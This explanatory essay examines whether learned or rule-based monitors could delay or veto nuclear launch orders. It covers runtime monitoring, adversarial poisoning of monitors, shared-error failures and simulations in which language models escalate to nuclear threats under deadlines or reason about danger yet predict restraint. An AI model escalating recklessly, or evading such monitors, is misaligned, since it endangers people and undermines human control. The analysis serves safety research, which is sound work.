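The risk appeared in 32 cases with no active alert. Under its normal instructions, which include a rule against inventing urgency, the model never raised an alarm. Under neutral instructions, it raised at least a minor one in 28 of the 32. The study covers one model, and the researcher also built the system, so the exact rates may not generalise. The model could only give advice, not block anything. But if changing the instructions can shift the false-alarm rate that far, a gate built on a language model would need a full review whenever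 anyone edited its instructions.

### Unfamiliar does not mean false

Another approach is to train a monitor to recognise inputs that differ from its training data, which researchers call *out-of-distribution detection*. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

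- A rule-based monitor checks that the aircraft is on a normal approach, for example within 3 nautical miles of the runway and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Engineers can verify and certify rules like these.
- A statistical monitor learns the usual range of brightness, colour saturation and two other image properties, and rejects images outside it.
- A third monitor examines the network's internal activity and rejects results that do not resemble its past correct ones.

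The researchers trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They also made 15 degraded versions of each test image, with fog, blur, noise or altered brightness. Learned monitors are useful for this kind of damage, which the rule-based monitor could not detect because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same.

These monitors had a blocking role, but they worked on stored images, not in flight. Dario and colleagues score them on the share of dangerous images they accept and the share of safe images they reject, which correspond to failures on demand and spurious trips.

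A learned monitor would have a worse problem in a nuclear gate, because a real nuclear attack would be unlike anything in its training data, while a sensor fault might closely resemble earlier faults. A gate that blocked orders because the evidence was unfamiliar would therefore be most likely to block an order when the attack was real and the order valid.

The usual remedy for unfamiliar inputs is more data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how finding such inputs can prompt engineers to retrain both the model and its detector. Engineers would have almost no data for retraining a nuclear gate, because there are no recent wartime orders and few known serious false alarms.

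Simulation could produce thousands of cases, but many would be variations on the same few events. Dario and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. They put all the images of a runway in either the training set or the validation set, because images of the same runway are too similar to provide a separate test. The simulated attacks would also reflect what their designers expected, and an enemy might do something else.

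### Errors shared with early warning

Standards normally forbid a safety monitor from using a learned model's output. *Synergistic Simplex* identifies when engineers can safely relax that ban. The safety layer in its design detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a geometric rule, and brakes if the learned driving software has missed one. It also uses lane-marking positions from the learned software, so that it does not brake hard for an obstacle in another lane.

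In a driving simulator, the researchers made the learned software ignore an obstacle in the car's own lane. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the safety layer and in none with it. When they put the obstacle beside the lane instead, an older safety layer without lane information stopped the car needlessly in most runs, and the car finished the route in one of ten. With lane information, the car finished seven and still had no collisions. So learned information can reduce spurious trips. The layer did have a blocking role in this experiment, but a fixed rule detected the obstacles, and the researchers assumed that the lane positions were correct.

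The proof allows the monitor to use learned information only if it is independent of the component the monitor checks. It fails if the information comes from something that component also relies on. Let a be the chance that a mistake by the component causes harm when nothing stops it, and b the chance that the same underlying fault also misleads the monitor. The chance of harm is then

a × b,

where it would have been zero with an independent monitor that worked.

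A president deciding on nuclear use relies partly on software that merges warning data. If the gate used the same software's output, one fault could cause both to err. Suppose half of serious false alarms would lead to an order (a = 0.5), and the fault would make the gate wrongly pass 80% of those orders (b = 0.8). Then 40% of serious false alarms would end in an order that the gate passes.

A separately trained model would not necessarily solve this, since it might learn from the same sensor archives. Adding more sources would not necessarily solve it either. Shanahan warns that errors can spread between linked AI systems, and that leaders may not know AI has shaped the reports they read. Fifty reports that seem to agree might all depend on one faulty analysis. This weakens the main argument for a learned monitor, which is that it can compare many sources.

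### Enemies and officers

Comparing many sources also gives an enemy more ways to interfere. A code check reads one short message, while a learned monitor might read satellite images, intercepted messages and news, all of which an enemy can partly control. Shanahan expects adversaries to use fake recordings and tailored disinformation to distort warning indicators. The Federation of American Scientists lists two other methods, poisoning the training data and altering inputs in ways too small for people to see.

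To prevent retaliation, the enemy would only have to create enough doubt about whether an attack was happening to trip the monitor. Designers could make the monitor harder to trip, but then it would also catch fewer false alarms.

An officer deciding whether to override a learned model's block would have trouble checking it. When a fixed rule blocks an order, the system can show which condition failed, such as a code that does not match. A learned model could write a plausible explanation that cites dozens of sources, and the officer might have less than ten minutes to check them. Workshop participants were less worried about AI outputs that people can validate without time pressure, but officers would be under time pressure during a missile attack. They might accept every block, which would leave the decision to the model, or override every block, which would make the gate useless.

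### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested eight language models, all older than the best now available. Experts wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In those 76, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Varying the country and wording produced 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers in total.

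On the escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it recommended nuclear threats or use in some runs but not in others. Google's Gemini was the most consistent, with matching answers on 72% of questions, and DeepSeek was the least, at 25%. Developers could make a model's answers repeatable by removing the randomness from how it picks its words, but that wouldn't show that the answers were right. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it measures consistency and tendencies, not accuracy.

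The models recommended actual nuclear use in fewer than 2% of their escalation answers. If such a model served as the monitor and passed only the orders it would have recommended itself, it would block almost every order in these scenarios, including valid ones. Its developers would have to train it to judge whether an order was authentic and well founded, regardless of whether it would have recommended the order itself.

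In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play opposing national leaders in 21 simulated crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Its median peak on an escalation scale rose from 175 to 900, where 450 means the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Even so, a monitor that behaved well in tests without time pressure might behave differently during a missile attack.

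The simulation also included accidents, in which the computer replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate moves. But opponents saw only the move, while a gate on a state's own orders would also have access to codes and message logs, so this is weaker evidence against a learned monitor than it seems.

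More relevantly, the models often listed signs of danger in their private reasoning and then predicted restraint anyway. A monitor must both notice an inconsistency and weigh it correctly.

In both experiments, the models advised or commanded, and never had to check someone else's order and decide whether to block it. So there is still no measurement of how often a language model would block valid orders or pass invalid ones.

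### Can AI help prove a monitor correct?

In 2020 Cofer asked whether engineers could really build monitors that were easier to verify than the learned components they checked. AI may make that requirement less strict by doing much of the work of verification. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the method:

1. Engineers write a formal specification of what the monitor must do.
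2. An AI model proposes a program, and possibly a proof that it meets the specification.
3. An independent checker accepts the result or finds a fault, such as an input that the program handles wrongly.
4. If there is a fault, the AI model revises its proposal and the checker tries again.

The AI model can be unreliable, because people have to trust only the specification and the checker. This should make proof possible for much larger rule-based monitors than people can verify by hand, such as a program that checks an order against hundreds of pages of war plans. For now this is only an expectation, though a well-founded one, because Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda and do not report a newly verified monitor.

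There has been much less progress on verifying learned monitors themselves. Zheng and colleagues consider small "guardrail" models a realistic starting point, and verifying unrestricted general-purpose models a distant goal. Engineers can also often prove only modest properties of a neural network. They might show that its verdict stays the same if every sensor reading changes by up to 1%, but the verdict could still be wrong.

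A proof also cannot establish that the specification was right. Call the specification S. The proof shows that, for every order,

if the gate passes the order, the order meets S.

A government also wants to know that every order meeting S is valid and that every valid order will pass. The proof establishes neither, because whether an order is valid depends on facts outside the program. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose perception software leaves out a pedestrian. The rest of the system can then work correctly, but from a wrong description of the street.

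Suppose S requires satellites and radar to each report at least ten missiles. A proof could show that the gate applies this rule correctly to every input. The gate would still block retaliation after a real attack with nine missiles, and pass an order if faults produced ten false tracks on each system. AI could search for cases like these and suggest a different threshold, but any change would trade one kind of error for the other.

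## What would a machine veto on nuclear use have to look like?

Nobody seems to have published a detailed design for a machine that would judge a leader's order to use nuclear weapons and could block it. The closest published idea would restrain machines rather than leaders. In July 2026 Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, urged nuclear-armed states to install automated "tripwires" or "firebreaks" that prevent any step towards nuclear use without human approval. His speech, which the association published, gives examples, such as keeping AI warning software physically disconnected from launch authority, but no design. These firebreaks would let through any order a human had approved, even one based on a false alarm.

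Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, later proposed that governments hold technical talks on firebreaks. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a research project that plans to draw up a list of options and test them in tabletop exercises. The project's organisers call earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot".

In the early 1990s, a US advisory committee chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick was asked to assess how well the command system prevented unauthorised use while still carrying out valid orders on time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that promotes such "fail-safe reviews", outlines the declassified parts of the committee's report in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). One study group considered a different kind of block, devices that could stop a weapon after launch, and identified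 five options: "passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source".

Judging by the names, an active-destruct device would destroy a missile on receiving a signal, and an active-enable device would disable the missile unless it received one. If so, losing the signal would let an unauthorised missile continue with an active-destruct device and stop an authorised one with an active-enable device. The committee also considered the coded locks that the Navy later added to its missile submarines, but there is no public evidence that the Pentagon adopted any of the post-launch devices.

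Congress ordered a second review in 2022. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) states that the Trump administration had made no public statement about the review by October 2025. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers considered an automated hold.

Other proposals would create delay through policy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) calls on states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launch on warning. Leaders could abandon such a policy in a crisis, but a machine might enforce it for a few minutes. The hypothetical designs below apply other industries' experience to machine-enforced delay and do not describe any government's plan.

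### Three places to put it

A veto could delay action on a warning, check an order on its way to the crews, or set a condition at the weapon.

| | Hold on acting on a warning | Check on an order in transmission | Condition at the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it checks** | Whether independent kinds of sensor report the same attack | Codes, format and the sender's authority | A code, or the weapon's flight or location |
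| **State after a block** | The order waits and leaders can reconsider | Crews receive nothing, and the sender learns of the block | The weapon stays inert |
| **Who can override** | The leader together with a second official | Senior officers, by a separate route | People with the right code before launch, nobody afterwards |
| **How long a block lasts** | Minutes, up to a fixed limit | Until someone corrects and resends the order | Until someone unlocks the weapon, or permanently after launch |
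| **Cost of a false block** | Decision time, and perhaps silo-based missiles | Delay or loss of every weapon in the order | Usually one weapon |

Only the first of these addresses false alarms, because an order prompted by a false alarm still carries valid codes. The other two can stop forged orders and some unauthorised launches.

At least one check in the weapon itself already works as a narrow machine veto on valid orders. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023), a guided missile must not produce a nuclear explosion unless it confirms that it is heading for an authorised target. The chance of a wrong confirmation must be below one in 1,000 per missile. This kind of check is possible because engineers can define the right answer in advance, which they cannot do when the question is whether a warning is real.

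Placement also changes how errors add up. Suppose an order covers 100 weapons, and each weapon has its own check that wrongly blocks 1% of valid orders, independently of the others. These checks wrongly block one weapon on average and practically never block all 100. A single check in transmission with the same error rate also blocks one weapon on average, but it has a 1% chance of blocking all 100, so separate checks are much safer for positive control.

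For negative control it is the other way round. If an invalid order reaches all 100 weapons and each check independently passes 1% of such orders, the chance that at least one weapon accepts it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A single check in transmission would let the order through only 1% of the time. Using both would further reduce the danger from invalid orders but would also block more valid ones.

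### A hold on unconfirmed warnings

Suppose a state has silo-based missiles and two kinds of warning sensor, satellites and radars, and wants a time-limited hold on launch for cases when the two disagree.

The definition of "disagree" determines when the hold begins. In the first minutes of a real attack, the satellites would report missiles that the radars could not yet detect. If the hold began whenever one kind of sensor reported an attack and the other had not confirmed it, it would delay some valid orders by design. A narrower trigger could start the hold only if the radars had not detected the missiles by the time they should have. That would avoid most needless holds, but by then the president might already have given the order and the crews might have carried it out. Only the broad trigger covers a hasty decision, so the example uses it.

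The hold would not apply if no sensor reported an attack, so it would not stop a deliberate first strike. The monitor could also miss a false alarm that affected both kinds of data. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor information would almost certainly have believed the training scenario that reached US warning computers in November 1979. Staff recognised the false alarm by checking directly with the satellites and radars. The monitor would therefore have to read each kind of sensor separately, before any software merged the data.

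The hold would end as soon as the second kind of sensor confirmed the attack or after a fixed time, whichever came first. A simple timer, separate from the monitor, would enforce the limit so that a crashed monitor could not prolong the hold. Later reports of the same attack would not restart the timer, because a series of short holds could add up to a refusal.

Officers at the command centre should keep the order and send it themselves when the hold ends, unless the president has cancelled it. If the gate stored and forwarded the order instead, it would need a transmitter. Leaving the sending to officers also fits US policy better. Congress has endorsed "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", and the former US official Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that this suggests more than the president giving an order. If an attack killed the president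 during the hold, the officers would still have a valid order to send. A cancellation might fail to reach them, so it would need a route that did not pass through the gate.

An override would let people end the hold early. It should work through a switch that the monitor's software cannot affect, and the people using it should have information from outside the monitor, such as a direct line to the radar stations. It is harder to decide whether the president should be able to use the override alone. If so, a president who believed a false alarm could cancel the hold at once, which would make the hold little more than a warning. Requiring a second official would make the hold stronger but limit the president's authority. That limit may be more acceptable because it would last only a few minutes, after which the president's order would proceed without anyone else's consent.

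The designers would also have to decide what happens when a kind of sensor stops working. An attacker might destroy the radars first, and if the gate treated silent radars as a lack of confirmation, the attacker would gain the full length of the hold. For silo-based missiles, it is probably better to lift the hold when the gate detects that one kind of sensor is out of service, and to warn staff that they have lost this protection. But a single fault could then both create a false alarm and cut off the radars, removing the hold when it was needed. Submarines can usually wait, so the gate could keep the hold for them.

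Finally, the gate would log each hold, the readings that caused it, who overrode it and why, and any time the gate spent out of service. It should also record every warning that would have led to a hold, even if nobody gave an order. Real orders are too rare to learn from, but unconfirmed warnings are more common, and reviewers could use them to see how often the trigger behaved as intended. The log would have to be secret and separate from the command network.

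Even a well-designed hold might stop only a minority of mistaken orders. For it to work, the hold has to begin, nobody can override it, and new evidence has to persuade the president to cancel before it ends. If these have probabilities of 80%, 70% and 60% (invented figures), the hold stops

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 34%

of orders based on false alarms. Making the monitor perfect would raise this only to 42%, because the other two steps depend on people and on time.

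### One minute or ten?

Ford estimates that a Russian missile attack would leave 20 minutes from briefing to impact, and that carrying out an order would take five to ten of them. The president would therefore have to give the order within 10 to 15 minutes of the briefing. A hold that begins when the president gives the order leaves less time to decide. A hold that begins at the briefing runs while the president is deciding, so it delays only an order given before the hold ends.

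| Length of hold | Time left to decide, if the hold starts with the order | Delay to an order given 4 minutes after the briefing, if the hold starts with the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9–14 minutes | None |
| 3 minutes | 7–12 minutes | None |
| 5 minutes | 5–10 minutes | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 0–5 minutes | 6 minutes |

Vaddi told ChinaTalk that the US system has always tried to maximise decision time. A ten-minute hold that began with the order would reduce that time, and on the less favourable estimate would leave none. If the hold began at the briefing instead, the order could go out at minute 10 and the crews would finish between minutes 15 and 20, which is in time but may leave no margin.

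The right length for a hold depends on when new evidence arrives. If the radars can confirm or contradict the satellites eight minutes after the briefing, a five-minute hold starting at the briefing would end three minutes too soon to help with an early order. An eight-minute hold would be long enough and would still leave the president two to seven minutes to give an order and have it carried out in time. A one-minute hold might catch a slip of the hand or give an adviser time to object, but new evidence would rarely arrive during it.

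The hold should end at minute eight even if the radars still show nothing, although the president would then have a strong reason to suspect a false alarm. If continued disagreement could extend the hold, an adversary that deceived the radars could block retaliation until the missiles landed.

These figures depend on one estimate for one kind of attack. Missiles fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner, and an eight-minute hold might then last longer than the time available to decide. A state that feared such an attack on its silos would have to either shorten the hold so much that it would no longer be useful or accept that it might lose the missiles in them.

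### A ceiling on accidental launch

Governments could agree on how much risk they will accept instead of prescribing a particular safeguard. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose limiting the probability of an accidental nuclear launch, for example to below one in 10 million per year. Each state could choose how to meet that limit, with or without AI.

The idea comes from civil nuclear power, where by 1986 the US regulator had set a goal of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan also cite the regulator's example of a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet. The manufacturer can decide whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it.

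To check a design against the limit, analysts would draw an *event tree*, which starts with a fault and follows every way the safeguards could respond. Saltini and Pan's example starts with an AI system that invents threat data. With invented numbers, suppose this happens once a year. Other systems fail to correct it one time in 100, staff who check the original data miss it one time in 20, and leaders act on it one time in 50. The chance of a mistaken launch is then

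1/100 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/100,000

per year, or 100 times the ceiling. A gate that stopped 99% of these launches would just bring the design within the limit. But if the false data also deceived the gate in 5% of cases, the risk would still be about six times too high.

The US Air Force already has a stricter limit for a narrower danger. Its manual requires the chance of an inadvertent programmed launch to be below one in a trillion per ground-launched missile over the system's lifetime. For a force of 400 missiles, that adds up to one in 2.5 billion. Even if all that risk fell in a single year, it would be 250 times lower than Saltini and Pan's example. However, the Air Force figure covers equipment faults, not a president who orders a launch because of a false alarm. If "accidental launch" meant only equipment faults, these missiles would already be required to meet the proposed ceiling,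 so an agreement would have to state that mistaken orders count too.

If the limit on accidental launches were one in 10 million per year and covered launches after false alarms, nobody could demonstrate compliance from experience. By the 3/n rule, about 80 years without an accidental launch show only that the risk is probably below 4% per year. Confirming the limit would take 30 million years without one. It would also be hard to show by analysis that the risk is that low. If a serious false alarm happens once a decade, no more than one in a million of them may end in a launch. That would take six independent barriers that each fail one time in ten, and people who work from the same warning data are not independent barriers.

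Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They note that risk calculations handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the danger with confidence or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

The method is probably more useful for comparing designs than for certifying one. If two designs face the same false alarms, analysts may be able to show that one is ten times safer without knowing how often the alarms occur. A standard method would make such comparisons easier, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that US defence and nuclear agencies develop one together.

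### Why one limit is not enough

A ceiling on passing invalid orders needs a matching limit on blocking valid ones, just as industrial designers need a maximum rate of spurious trips. Without the second limit, a gate that blocked every order would meet any ceiling on accidental launch. Governments would not install that gate, but they might accept one that blocked some valid orders. The Air Force manual also limits only one kind of error, since its numerical limits on launching, arming and releasing weapons cover only inadvertent or faulty actions.

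Such a limit could build on a measure the US military already has. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, describes a 2020 US Strategic Command instruction that his institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. It requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon within the time limit. The measured time starts when the message is sent and ends when the weapon is released. A gate that blocked a valid message, or held it too long after officers had sent it, would lower this probability. A hold before sending would not affect the probability, so it would need a separate limit.

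The results are classified, but one published standard indicates what the command tolerates. The command rates radio connections between its airborne launch control system and missile launch sites as fully satisfactory at a 99% success rate over 12 months and unacceptable below 96%. If a link worked 99% of the time and a gate wrongly blocked 1% of valid orders, about 98% of valid orders would get through. If the gate blocked 4%, only about 95% would, which is below the 96% minimum. These ratings apply to a backup link in peacetime, so they are only a rough guide.

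Hayes also points out that Strategic Command does not combine the crews' figure with the reliability of the weapons, so nobody knows the overall chance that a valid order would succeed. He worries that the separate figures make commanders too confident. If so, adding a gate could have a side benefit, because the command would have to calculate the overall chance to see how much the gate reduced it.

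The limit on accidental launch would be a probability per year, and the limit on wrongful blocks would be a probability per valid order. The second would also need a maximum total delay and a separate figure for wartime, when damaged sensors and deliberate interference would make wrongful blocks more likely. A government could publish the first limit as reassurance, but it would probably keep the second secret, because an adversary could use it to estimate the chance of escaping retaliation.

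### Could a state declare it, or prove it?

A state could announce a veto without negotiating with anyone, just as NTI notes that each government can carry out a fail-safe review by itself. France offers a precedent for openness, since its defence code describes the *Contrôle gouvernemental*, a system of safeguards that separates the chain responsible for the security of nuclear weapons from the chain that carries out orders. Berghofer considers this proof that a state can explain its safeguards without revealing secrets, although French officials regard the system as specific to their own arsenal.

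A declaration could state that a hold exists, what kind of mistake it is meant to catch, and that humans can override it. The sensors and exact trigger could stay secret. So could the length of a hold on silo-based missiles, since an attacker who knew it could plan around it. The UN resolution that the United States and Russia opposed in 2025 urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on how they keep AI in nuclear command systems under human control. A declared hold could be part of such a policy. Kimball goes further and wants military officials to report regularly on their AI tools and submit to independent audits.

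Proving the declaration to an adversary would be much harder. Lin argues that limits on AI in nuclear command are "fundamentally unverifiable", because inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a determined state could disguise the code's purpose. A timer and a switch would be easier to inspect than a learned model, but the owner could bypass them once the inspectors left.

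An inspector who understood a gate well enough to confirm that it worked might also learn how to trigger it and block a launch. Older arms control mostly avoided this danger, because counting missiles does not help anyone stop them from launching.

The lack of verification matters less for a veto than for a limit on missiles, because a state that installs a veto reduces its own risk of a mistaken launch whether or not its rival does. But a rival that doubts the veto is real is not reassured by it, and has no added reason to install one itself. Berghofer likewise is not certain that Russia or China would respond to greater openness by France, Britain and the United States.

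Domestic reviewers could check more than foreign inspectors could. According to Berghofer, semi-independent teams with access to classified information carried out both US fail-safe reviews. A similar team could test a gate, read its log and report to the legislature in secret. The team could establish how often the gate had been out of service, but not whether a government would leave it switched on in a crisis.
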